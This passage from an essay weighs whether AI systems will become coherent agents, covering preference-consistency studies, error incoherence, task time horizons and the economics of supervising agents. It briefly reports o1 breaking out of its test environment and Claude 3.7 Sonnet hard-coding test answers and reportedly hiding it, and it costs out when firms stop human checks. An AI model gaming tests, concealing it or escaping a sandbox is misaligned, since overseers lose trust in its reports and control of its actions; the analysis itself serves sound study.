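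Hyperbolic discounting makes an agent change its mind as time passes. Suppose an agent values a sum as the amount divided by (1 + 0.1t), where t is the delay in months. It would take $1,000 today over $1,080 next month, because 1,080 / 1.1 is only about $982. But it would choose $1,080 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12, because today it values them at about $470 and $455. If it uses the same formula a year later, it will want to reverse that choice and may pay to do so. On this test, the larger models looked less coherent than the smaller ones.

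### Making an option slightly better

Philosophers have long complained that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model's preferences remain consistent when the options change a little. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B.

Each outcome taken from the *Utility Engineering* set became the middle of a seven-statement ladder, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, and people sent 35 of the ladders back for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked that the steps were in the right order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 remained.

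In a hypothetical example, a ladder describes a treatment for chronic pain that barely works on the lowest step and works completely on the highest, and a comparison statement says that a city gets a new concert hall. A model that prefers the step-4 treatment to the hall should not prefer the hall to the step-5 treatment. If it does, and it also prefers step 5 to step 4, its preferences form the kind of cycle that a money pump exploits.

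Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with half the trials in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement produced seven win rates, which should never fall from one step to the next. The sequence 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 passes, but it would fail if the fifth number were 0.45. A model's monotonicity score is the share of its 3,000 sequences that pass. The researchers tested several models both with and without reasoning, in which the model works through the question at length before it answers.

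| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. Nano, the smallest model, did better with reasoning than the standard model did without it. Mini beat the standard model both with and without reasoning, so coherence in this sense did not simply rise with size. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, which trains small models to imitate larger ones, may make them more consistent, but they did not test this. Reasoning also didn't help every model. Opus and Nemotron improved only slightly with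 it, and GLM-4.5 got worse.

The score is strict because a single small dip fails a whole sequence. Most sequences broadly rose even when they failed. The score is also lenient in one way that makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that always chose the concert hall, however good the treatment became, would pass every time. Opus 4.6 has the highest score and also had unusually flat win rates. When Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on for the GPT-5.4 models, fewer sequences showed a statistically clear trend: the share fell from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano, from 82.3% to 70.0% for Mini and from 77.2% to 66.3% for the standard model. So some of the improvement from reasoning may come from models responding less to the steps, rather than responding to them more consistently. Responding less isn't necessarily a fault, since even the weaker treatments for someone's pain should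 win every time if the alternative is a parrot.

The failures are still hard to explain away. Models choosing between two steps of the same ladder picked the better one about 97% of the time on average. The standard GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet 58.7% of its sequences contained a reversal. Its choices about the concert hall contradicted its view of which treatment was better. The failures don't look like Thornley's preferential gaps either, because the models usually chose the same option nearly every time instead of splitting their choices evenly.

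Consistency also varied a lot by subject. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for statements about life and species but only 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learn from. People argue more about religious freedom than about whether it's good to save a life.

### One ranking or several

If a model learns from millions of authors who disagree, its choices might form cycles for the same reason the warehouse board's votes did. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for something similar inside single models.

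Researchers asked seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. They then checked whether random noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies in the models' choices. Under the usual assumptions about noise, if a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often and by too much for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

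A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. In the driving dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as though it drew on nearly five rankings, while one was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's choices. But it took about three to account for Gemma 4's choices about jokes. The pattern extended beyond questions of taste. It took nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have a correct order. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the choices look as if they came from several sets of values, not that they found separate sets inside the models. All seven models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

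A later test of moral choices gave more support to the idea of a single ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave each of five models 12 sets of moral choices, which varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles could account for a model's choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but no model's choices could be explained this way in all 12 of its sets.

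The theorem also requires more than a ranking, because expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge these differences consistently, by asking them to estimate what a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay $50 for a chair and $30 for a lamp, they should be willing to add $20 to swap the lamp for the chair. The models' estimates departed from this pattern too much for a single utility function to summarise them faithfully. The models were judging the preferences of the person they served, not their own. But a purchasing agent has to make such judgements, and inconsistent ones can lead it to make bad trades on its owner's behalf.

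### Whether stated preferences guide action

A model could give perfectly consistent answers about pairs of outcomes and then act without regard to them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models were highly consistent by this measure.

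Next, the researchers asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either one the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked near the bottom. A panel of other AI models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was for. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

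The models could do better work when told that the competition was important and that they had to perform well, which produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. They did worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated outcome. The null result therefore doesn't come from judges being unable to detect differences.

The models may still have preferences that matter. A conscientious translator does her best work whether the client gives the profits to a hospital or an opera house, and that doesn't make her incoherent. A company that trains a model to follow instructions well would want the same from it. But the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict an AI's behaviour from a utility function fitted to its answers, because in this case the function was accurate but didn't predict how hard the model would try.

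Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, came closer to the situations real agents face by giving nine models simulated jobs that each ended in a difficult decision. In one, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions require it to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals spill. In another, the agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In a third, it can answer a customer's question about data policy directly or send a link, which its employer prefers.

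The researchers wrote each scenario at five levels of seriousness, with five wordings per level that kept every relevant fact the same. They ran each combination 100 times. At a single level of seriousness, rewording could change how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. This difference exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario for eight of the nine models.

The models did respond sensibly to the stakes. Averaged over the different wordings, their choices usually moved in one direction or stayed the same as the situation grew more serious. But their overall scores did not track capability. GPT-5.4 came last, behind the much older Llama 3.3. Libert and colleagues warn against using three scenarios to rank models, and the scoring gives an advantage to a model that sticks rigidly to one rule. The results are still enough to show that a highly capable model can choose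 differently because somebody rephrased the job.

A utility function that assigned value to particular wordings could account even for this behavior, but it would be as unhelpful as the twitching creature's. A supplier could also manipulate such an agent by learning which phrasing gets an order approved and using it every time.

### Whether mistakes are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question: when AI systems fail, do they fail in the same way each time? A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal should make consistent errors. One that is merely confused should make scattered ones. To tell these apart, they used a standard formula from statistics,

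error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a delivery will take 10 days. One agent, asked repeatedly, always predicts 13. Its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, so its error is 9 and its error-incoherence is 0 / 9 = 0. Another agent predicts 7 days half the time and 13 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9. Its error is also 9, and its error-incoherence is 9 / 9 = 1. If this second agent improves and predicts 9 or 11 equally often, its error falls from 9 to 1, but its error-incoherence stays at 1.

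Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about risky AI behaviour. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. They adapted the formula to each kind of answer. For software, they compared which automated tests the code passed on each attempt.

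On all the tasks, the longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. When the reasoning was longer than the median for that question, variance made up a larger share of the error than when it was shorter, even though the two groups of answers were about equally accurate.

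The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. On easy questions, the errors they did make were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were just as scattered or more so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

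Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. If a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 8, its error-incoherence is 8 / 12, or 67%. Averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 2 and the error-incoherence to 2 / 6, or 33%. This works for questions, but an agent can't repeat an action such as paying an invoice and average the results.

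Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics think their measure, error-incoherence, can't support that conclusion. It describes the makeup of a system's errors but not their size, so an agent that is almost always right can still score 1, the most incoherent result. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, the most coherent. An agent can also be consistent about what it wants while making scattered mistakes about how to get it, like a chess player who always tries to win but blunders on a different move each game.

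The measure would show bias if a system consistently steered towards an outcome its makers didn't want and the test included situations that revealed this. But an agent with a bad goal might have good reason to answer test questions correctly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need tasks with a definite right answer, which limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals.

The critics also doubt the explanation for the trend. A model makes more mistakes on harder questions, and unless it also gives one particular wrong answer more consistently, variance will make up a larger share of its error. Comparing answers to the same question deals with part of this problem, but even then, it may be possible to justify more of the available answers with a long chain of reasoning than with a short one. The pattern would then come from the question itself, and almost anyone answering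 that question would show it too.

The finding about long reasoning is compatible with the improvement that Ajayi and colleagues saw when they turned reasoning on. They changed a setting, whereas error-incoherence rose most steeply when a model happened to think for longer than it usually did on a question. When Hägele and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning through the models' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may well benefit from being allowed to reason more, even if an unusually long train of thought is a sign that it's stuck.

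### Staying on a long task

The evidence of improvement is much stronger for long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often each model completes them. From this it estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not by how long the model can run.

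In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), and estimated that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above that length. It also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. So horizons have clearly grown a great deal, but the latest values are imprecise. A 50% horizon is also a modest standard for a business, since half the attempts at tasks of that length fail.

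An agent needs some consistency to finish a day's work. If it kept switching databases, it would spend the day undoing its own work. Some people therefore think the coherence that matters is the ability to complete long tasks, and point out that AI companies are working hard to increase it. They are right that an agent with this ability can be very effective, and it could be dangerous with the wrong goal.

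But a long task usually comes with a goal someone else chose and a way to tell whether the agent has reached it. If a programmer asks for a working payment system, the agent keeps going until the tests pass. It seldom has to weigh the payment system against somebody's privacy or next month's budget, and nobody checks whether it would make the same trade-off tomorrow. It might choose speed over readable code in one file, do the reverse in the next, and still finish. A time horizon therefore measures practical persistence, and it can grow from minutes to hours without the agent acquiring a single scale of value for all its choices.

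Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, expect capability and coherence to grow together. They argue that an agent on a long task must repeatedly decide whether to persist after a setback, change its approach, ask for help or give up, and that stable responses help it decide well. They concede that today's models don't keep a stable character, and drift further from their usual behaviour as a conversation goes on. Their evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues, so the same doubts apply.

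Their better argument is that developers have started to train models directly for consistency, teaching them to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail and to keep to one character. Tests like those with the ladders could help, because developers can reward models for passing them. If this works, future models may be far more consistent than present ones, whatever their size. That would happen because developers decided consistency was worth the cost of training, and they might reasonably stop once their agents were reliable enough to sell.

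## Do buyers and developers gain more from agents than from tools?

Even if agents never become strictly coherent, companies will build many of them if customers pay more for finished work than for advice. Barnett and colleagues are sure that customers will. In their example, a company can give its cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm for picking up rubbish, or it can build a robot that cleans the whole room by itself. A person has to be in the room to use the vacuum, however good it gets, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues think the same applies to virtually every job, so they conclude that AI that replaces workers will eventually beat AI that assists them.

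Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for tools in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and traffic and shows the driver the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent can both calculate which action would best serve some aim, and differ only in who acts on the result. He thought even very advanced AI could work as a tool, and would be extraordinarily useful and far safer that way.

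Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, disagrees. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016), he argues that agents will outdo tools because they act faster and more cheaply, and because choosing their own data and computations makes them more intelligent.

### The slowest step

According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Branwen applies this to people who supervise AI. Suppose an AI takes ten hours to prepare a contract and a lawyer takes one hour to check it. If a new model prepares the contract in six minutes, the AI is a hundred times faster, but the total time falls only from eleven hours to 66 minutes, so the firm gets its contracts ten times faster. Dropping the lawyer's check would have saved one hour out of eleven with the old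 model, but with the new one it would cut the total from 66 minutes to six.

High-frequency trading firms compete to trade a tiny fraction of a second earlier, so involving a person in each decision is a severe disadvantage. If that person accounts for half the delay, improving the program can at most double the firm's speed. Branwen thinks that no profitable firm in this business can have many people in the process, which makes it hard for anyone to step in when something goes wrong. In 2012, a faulty program at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

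People can also make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, he says, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Players now contribute mainly by preparing openings beforehand.

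Chess is an unusually favourable example, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning and a blunder loses only one game. Someone who uses an agent to negotiate a lease has to explain what they want, and may not discover for months that the agent misunderstood. Branwen makes a similar argument about airline pilots, because human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. But accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented, so they don't show whether an airline would be safer without pilots.

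### What a check is worth

A firm can work out roughly when to stop checking an agent's work. Suppose a one-hour check by a person costs $60, and a failure that nobody catches costs $2,000. If the check would prevent a failure in a fraction q of cases, it is worth making when

q × $2,000 > $60,

or when q is above 3%. Removing the check pays only when it would have prevented failures in fewer than 3% of cases.

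Both the agent and the reviewer affect q. If the agent fails 10% of the time and the reviewer catches half of the failures, q is 5%. The check then saves $100 on average and costs $60, so the firm should keep it. If a better model fails only 4% of the time and the reviewer still catches half of the failures, q is 2%, the check saves $40, and the firm should drop it. But q also falls to 2% if the agent still fails 10% of the time and a bored reviewer catches only one failure in five. The firm should then drop that reviewer too, though it might do better to find a more careful one.

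Better models bring more jobs below the threshold. Other changes move the threshold itself:

| Situation | Cost of check | Cost of failure to the firm | Drop the check when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60 | $2,000 | 3% |
| Failures are easier to put right | $60 | $500 | 12% |
| Failures are disastrous | $60 | $200,000 | 0.03% |
| Waiting loses $90 of business | $150 | $2,000 | 7.5% |
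| The work takes three hours to check | $180 | $2,000 | 9% |
| Other people bear half the loss | $60 | $1,000 | 6% |

Faster competitors make waiting expensive, because a firm may lose sales if its agent waits an hour for approval while a rival's agent answers customers at once. More capable agents may also do work that takes longer to check, which raises the failure rate below which the firm stops checking, just as the agents' actual failure rate is falling. When other people bear part of the loss from failures, the firm will stop checking sooner than they would want.

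A firm can also check only some of an agent's work. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a month. Checking them all would cost $60,000 and prevent 20 failures, which would otherwise cost $40,000. Suppose also that a rule flagging payments above $500 picks out 100 jobs, containing 16 of the 20 failures. Checking only those jobs would cost $6,000, and the four remaining failures would cost $8,000, for a total of $14,000.

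A firm that cares only about money may well want an agent that usually works alone but stops for approval when a job looks risky. Barnett and colleagues give a good reason not to have a person watching each agent, but that reason doesn't justify removing a supervisor who oversees a hundred of them.

### Whether agents also become more intelligent

Branwen thinks his argument about intelligence is the more important of the two. Choice can help when running an experiment, for example. A company comparing five advertisements could show each to the same number of people. Or it could start that way, then show the ones it is still unsure about to more people, and stop when the answer is clear. Branwen cites work in which adaptive designs like this gained 50% or more over an even split. Even a little choice can help a lot. If people join the shorter of two queues instead of picking one at random,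 the longest waits become much shorter, and giving them more queues to choose from adds relatively little.

Branwen finds similar gains inside AI systems. A neural network can do better if it chooses which parts of an image to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and when to consult a database. Branwen regards these choices as actions, so the methods that teach an AI to act well in the world can also teach it to choose well here. He also offers a short proof that agents can match or outperform tools. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, and it can do better where acting helps. He concedes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

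But a buyer can have many of these gains without giving up control. A network can choose which line of an invoice to read closely without being allowed to pay the invoice. The manager who wanted forty chairs could let a model decide how long to think and which catalogues to search, and still sign every order herself.

Branwen's argument is much stronger when an AI can learn only by acting on the world. A seller may need to try different prices on real customers, and a laboratory may need thousands of new experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If a scientist has to approve every experiment, the AI will learn more slowly as well as work more slowly. A company that lets its AI choose its own experiments could then have a faster system that, after a while, has also learned more.

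### What Carlsmith's 80% covers

Carlsmith considered more than what buyers want when he put the probability of strong incentives at 80%. His premise concerns AI systems that are better than the best people at tasks such as research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He gives three reasons to expect companies to build them:

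- *Usefulness.* Running an experiment or selling a product seems to require choosing actions by their likely results, especially in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error.
- *Available techniques.* Even if a task doesn't need a planner, the cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one general agent that learns new ones quickly.
- *By-products of sophistication.* A system trained to do something else, such as predict text, might develop planning that its makers neither intended nor noticed.

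Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar commercial point in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. In 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents or models built to power them. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to behave more like an agent as companies train it on harder problems. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. But this initiative was hardly accidental, since OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems.

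Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, there could be strong incentives to build agents that no customer particularly wants. Such incentives are less secure than they sound, because they would disappear if someone found a cheap alternative, such as an inexpensive way to make fire-resistant tables.

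The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that these abilities turn out not to be very useful. Companies might automate difficult work with collections of specialised systems that don't form a planner when combined. Carlsmith is wary of assuming that an AI needs the same abilities people use for a task, since such predictions have a poor record. For example, he might have expected an AI to need high-level planning to play the war game StarCraft well, but it is unclear whether DeepMind's AlphaStar does any.

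A planner in his sense can still be a tool, so his 80% is also not the probability that buyers will prefer to leave AI unsupervised. The premise therefore supports the claim that companies will build capable planners more strongly than the claim that they will let those planners operate unsupervised.

### Who gains from autonomous AI

Economists can compare the two arrangements more directly. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model one economy in which AI can work alone and another in which it can only advise. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. Solving the problem in a job produces one unit of output, and failing to solve it produces nothing. Workers who get stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each request uses a fraction h of the solver's time, whether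 or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can help

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. To use invented numbers, let the workers' knowledge be 0.5 and let h be 0.1. One solver can then help 20 workers. If her knowledge is 0.9, the workers complete 90% of their jobs and the team produces 18 units. If all 21 people worked alone, they would produce 20 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 10.9.

In the model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and each needs one unit of computing power. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is so plentiful that people can't work with all of it, so some autonomous agents have to work alone. An agent with knowledge of 0.5 produces 0.5 units alone, so competition sets its rent at 0.5. The solver can now replace her human workers with 20 AI agents. They produce 18 units, and she pays 10 in rent and keeps 8.

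Someone with knowledge of 0.3 does slightly better if AI can only advise. With its help, this person solves 50% of problems instead of 30%. One AI can advise about 14 such workers. If the AI can also work alone, the workers must split its rent of 0.5, and each keeps about 0.465. If it can't, the spare computing power has no other use, so the rent falls to zero and each worker keeps the full 0.5. But the solver then loses her AI workers and may have to compete with AI for advisory work.

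Ide and Talamàs find this pattern in general. Output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises. The most knowledgeable people benefit most from autonomous AI, and the least knowledgeable benefit most from advisory AI. Autonomous AI that knows no more than ordinary workers leaves the least knowledgeable worse off than before AI, partly because the best solvers leave to supervise machines. If it knows as much as the solvers, both the most and the least knowledgeable people gain. Owners of computing power also gain from autonomy, at least when computing power is plentiful, because their machines can earn rent without anyone to advise. Experts and the companies that supply AI therefore have the most to gain from autonomy, and they probably have more influence over what gets built than the people who would prefer an adviser.

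The result on output depends heavily on what happens when AI fails. In the model, an unsolved problem costs only the output it would have produced. Nobody receives the wrong medicine or has to repay a customer. If a failure also destroys L units of value, an AI with knowledge k that works alone is worth

k − (1 − k) × L.

If a job is worth $100 and a failure costs $2,000, L is 20. The AI then has to succeed more than 95% of the time for running it alone to be worthwhile. Below that level, a person or a program has to catch its mistakes, and autonomy may add nothing to output. Ide and Talamàs recognise that most real uses fall between their two extremes. For example, Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, automates much document review but can't argue a case in court.

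### How coherent an agent the market rewards

Even where autonomy is profitable, the buyer may not want an agent with one goal that governs everything it does. Rohin Shah has suggested an agent that plans only a day at a time. Each morning a person would decide what it should do, and the agent would work out how to do it. Shah thinks such an agent could be extremely powerful without pursuing a long-term goal, though he doesn't claim that it would be safe.

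A company whose agent plans for a whole year could beat a rival that instructs its agent every morning, but that depends on the business. If the morning instructions take half an hour at $60 an hour, they cost $600 over 20 working days. A year-long planner saves that money and might also find strategies that take months to pay off, such as letting stock run down before prices fall. It might also spend months carrying out a mistake. A shipping company could easily gain more than $600 a month from longer plans, but an office that needs chairs and toner probably couldn't.

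Long-term agents may also be harder to train. In reinforcement learning, an AI improves by trying a task many times and receiving a reward for doing well. Shah pointed out that training an AI chief executive this way would take far too long, because it would have to attempt the whole job many times. METR's measurements suggest that agents can now do tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more, but a chief executive's plans run for years.

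In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) thinks buyers will often want less than full coherence. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" to mean a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising utility. Every real machine with a goal is a pseudo-agent to some degree, since none can carry out Omohundro's full calculation. A thermostat is a very simple one, and a better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A machine much further along the same scale might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees.

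People want goal-directed AI because they can give it an objective and leave it to work out the steps. But few people can say exactly what they want, and many who worry about AI believe that pursuing a slightly wrong objective very hard has bad results. If they are right, buyers have a reason to avoid systems that do so. Grace therefore expects the market to favour pseudo-agents that get users most of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She still expects companies to build AI with more agency than is best for society, because other people will suffer some of the side effects.

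Critics reply that familiar methods can't achieve every objective, and that competition makes objectives harder. An AI that places political advertisements well might win an election for one party using only familiar methods. Once both parties have one, each needs an AI that can beat the other's, and the party that insists on predictable methods will probably lose. This argument is convincing for elections, trading and war, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but less convincing for most business. A hotel can have clean rooms without stopping the hotel next door from having them. An AI can also be inventive in one area without being coherent in all of them. A drug company might want a system that is inventive in finding molecules, but not in finding ways to increase the system's own budget.

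The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services instead of one agent. Carlsmith describes how such services could do the work of a chief executive. One system generates plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. Together they raise earnings, though none of them needs to be trying to do so. A company can also give some of these jobs to people, for example by having an actual panel review the plans.

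Carlsmith expects competition to push those people out as the other parts get faster. He also points out that the arrangement as a whole plans like an agent even if no part of it does. But the arrangement needn't be a coherent agent. The system that divides up tasks may favour speed while the one that forecasts earnings gives weight to every dollar, so the whole could be as inconsistent as the warehouse board. The company has to resolve the conflict only if it becomes expensive.

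The computer scientist Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency in a different way. *GPT as an intelligence forklift* (2023) compares a language model to a forklift, which lets a person of ordinary strength lift more than a champion weightlifter. Barak estimates that developers spent 99.9% of the computing power behind models like GPT-3.5 on training them to predict text. A small amount of further training turned the result into a chatbot, and a similar amount can turn it into an agent. Barak thinks most of the training has to be prediction, because a developer can't train a model through trillions of steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

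A commenter replied that if turning a predictor into an agent is so easy, competitive pressure will make people do it. Barak agreed that people would build agents and that the agents would be useful, but he argued that many agents with different aims could draw on the same predictor, which makes it less likely that one of them dominates the rest. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, so the 99.9% figure is probably out of date. If he is still broadly right, though, companies will build the predictor, which is the expensive part, anyway, and turning it into an agent will add little to the cost. That makes agents harder to prevent, but it gives no particular reason to expect them to be coherent.

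Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a powerful AI without goals. His "Scientist AI" would form theories about how the world works, estimate how likely each one is and answer questions on that basis. Branwen's arguments apply to this design because people would have to act on its answers, which takes time, and a rival AI that chose its own experiments might learn faster.

Bengio also proposes using Scientist AI to check agents. It would estimate the chance that an action would do harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This could help Scientist AI compete. If it caught the same failures as the $60 reviewer for $1, checking would be worthwhile whenever it prevented failures in more than 0.05% of cases, and the delay would probably be much shorter. A firm would then have good reason to check almost everything. But the firm would be buying the checker to use with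 an agent, so a successful Scientist AI might increase demand for agents instead of replacing them.

### Whether buyers will pay for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many predictions about AI, argue that businesses will demand control over AI because a system they can't control will make too many costly mistakes to be worth using. On this view, both Branwen and Barnett and colleagues compare a tool with an agent that always works, when the real alternative for many jobs is an agent that works only most of the time. Control can also increase sales, as it has with cars, which have become both safer and more powerful.

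Control depends partly on coherence, because buyers who pay for control want an agent to be consistent in the behaviour they care about. For example, a manager would like a purchasing agent to handle Monday's and Thursday's deliveries the same way. But she would also like it to stop when told and to ask before doing anything unusual, even if this makes the office a little more expensive to run. An agent focused only on cutting costs might not be willing to be interrupted.

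Competition can reward capability before anyone can reliably control the AI. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and some users reported that it hid this from them. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to cheat, but the available training methods rewarded cheating that went undetected. Anthropic described the problem in its own documentation, and programmers used the model anyway, presumably because they still found it useful.

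Buyers can pay for control only if they can recognise it. If an agent fails on one job in 20, a customer who tries it on 50 jobs has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the supplier will soon hear about it. An agent that fails on only one job in 10,000, but causes a $1 million loss each time, has an expected loss of $100 per job, yet the same trial has only a 0.5% chance of revealing the flaw. If this agent costs $20 less per job than one without the flaw, most customers will choose it and lose a net $80 per job on average.

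Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about mistakes that are frequent and easy to trace. For rare disasters, customers would need information from an insurer, a regulator or a public record of accidents to know which agent to avoid. Without that information, a developer that delays its agent for six months to find and fix a flaw that could cause a rare disaster will have trouble charging more for the agent, and may lose customers to a rival that released its own without checking for such flaws.

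## What do spending and use show so far?

Businesses have been buying AI agents for long enough to compare these arguments with what buyers do. If the incentive were as strong as Barnett and colleagues claim, companies would be spending on agents specifically, not just on AI. People would let agents run longer and check them less as they came to trust them. Companies that did this would earn more than those that used AI only for advice, and the AI companies, which get the best agents first, would be handing their own work to agents.

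Slow progress on any of these wouldn't refute the claim, because agents that can do a day's skilled work are still very new. The claim would be weakened more if experienced users supervised agents as closely as beginners do, or if companies tried agents and gave them up.

### Money for AI and money for agents

Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Investors evidently expect AI to be very profitable, but we can't tell from the total whether they expect the profit to come from autonomy, because the same data centre can run both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that sends them.

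Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, and asked about agents separately. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that the company had gone beyond experiments and pilots. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

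Even companies that use agents usually use them narrowly. Across all industries, no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing, and only 3% did in manufacturing. About 20% were scaling agents across the whole company, compared with 47% for chatbots. The survey also counts any AI that can plan and carry out several steps by itself, even if staff approve every step, in which case the AI may be closer to a tool than an agent.

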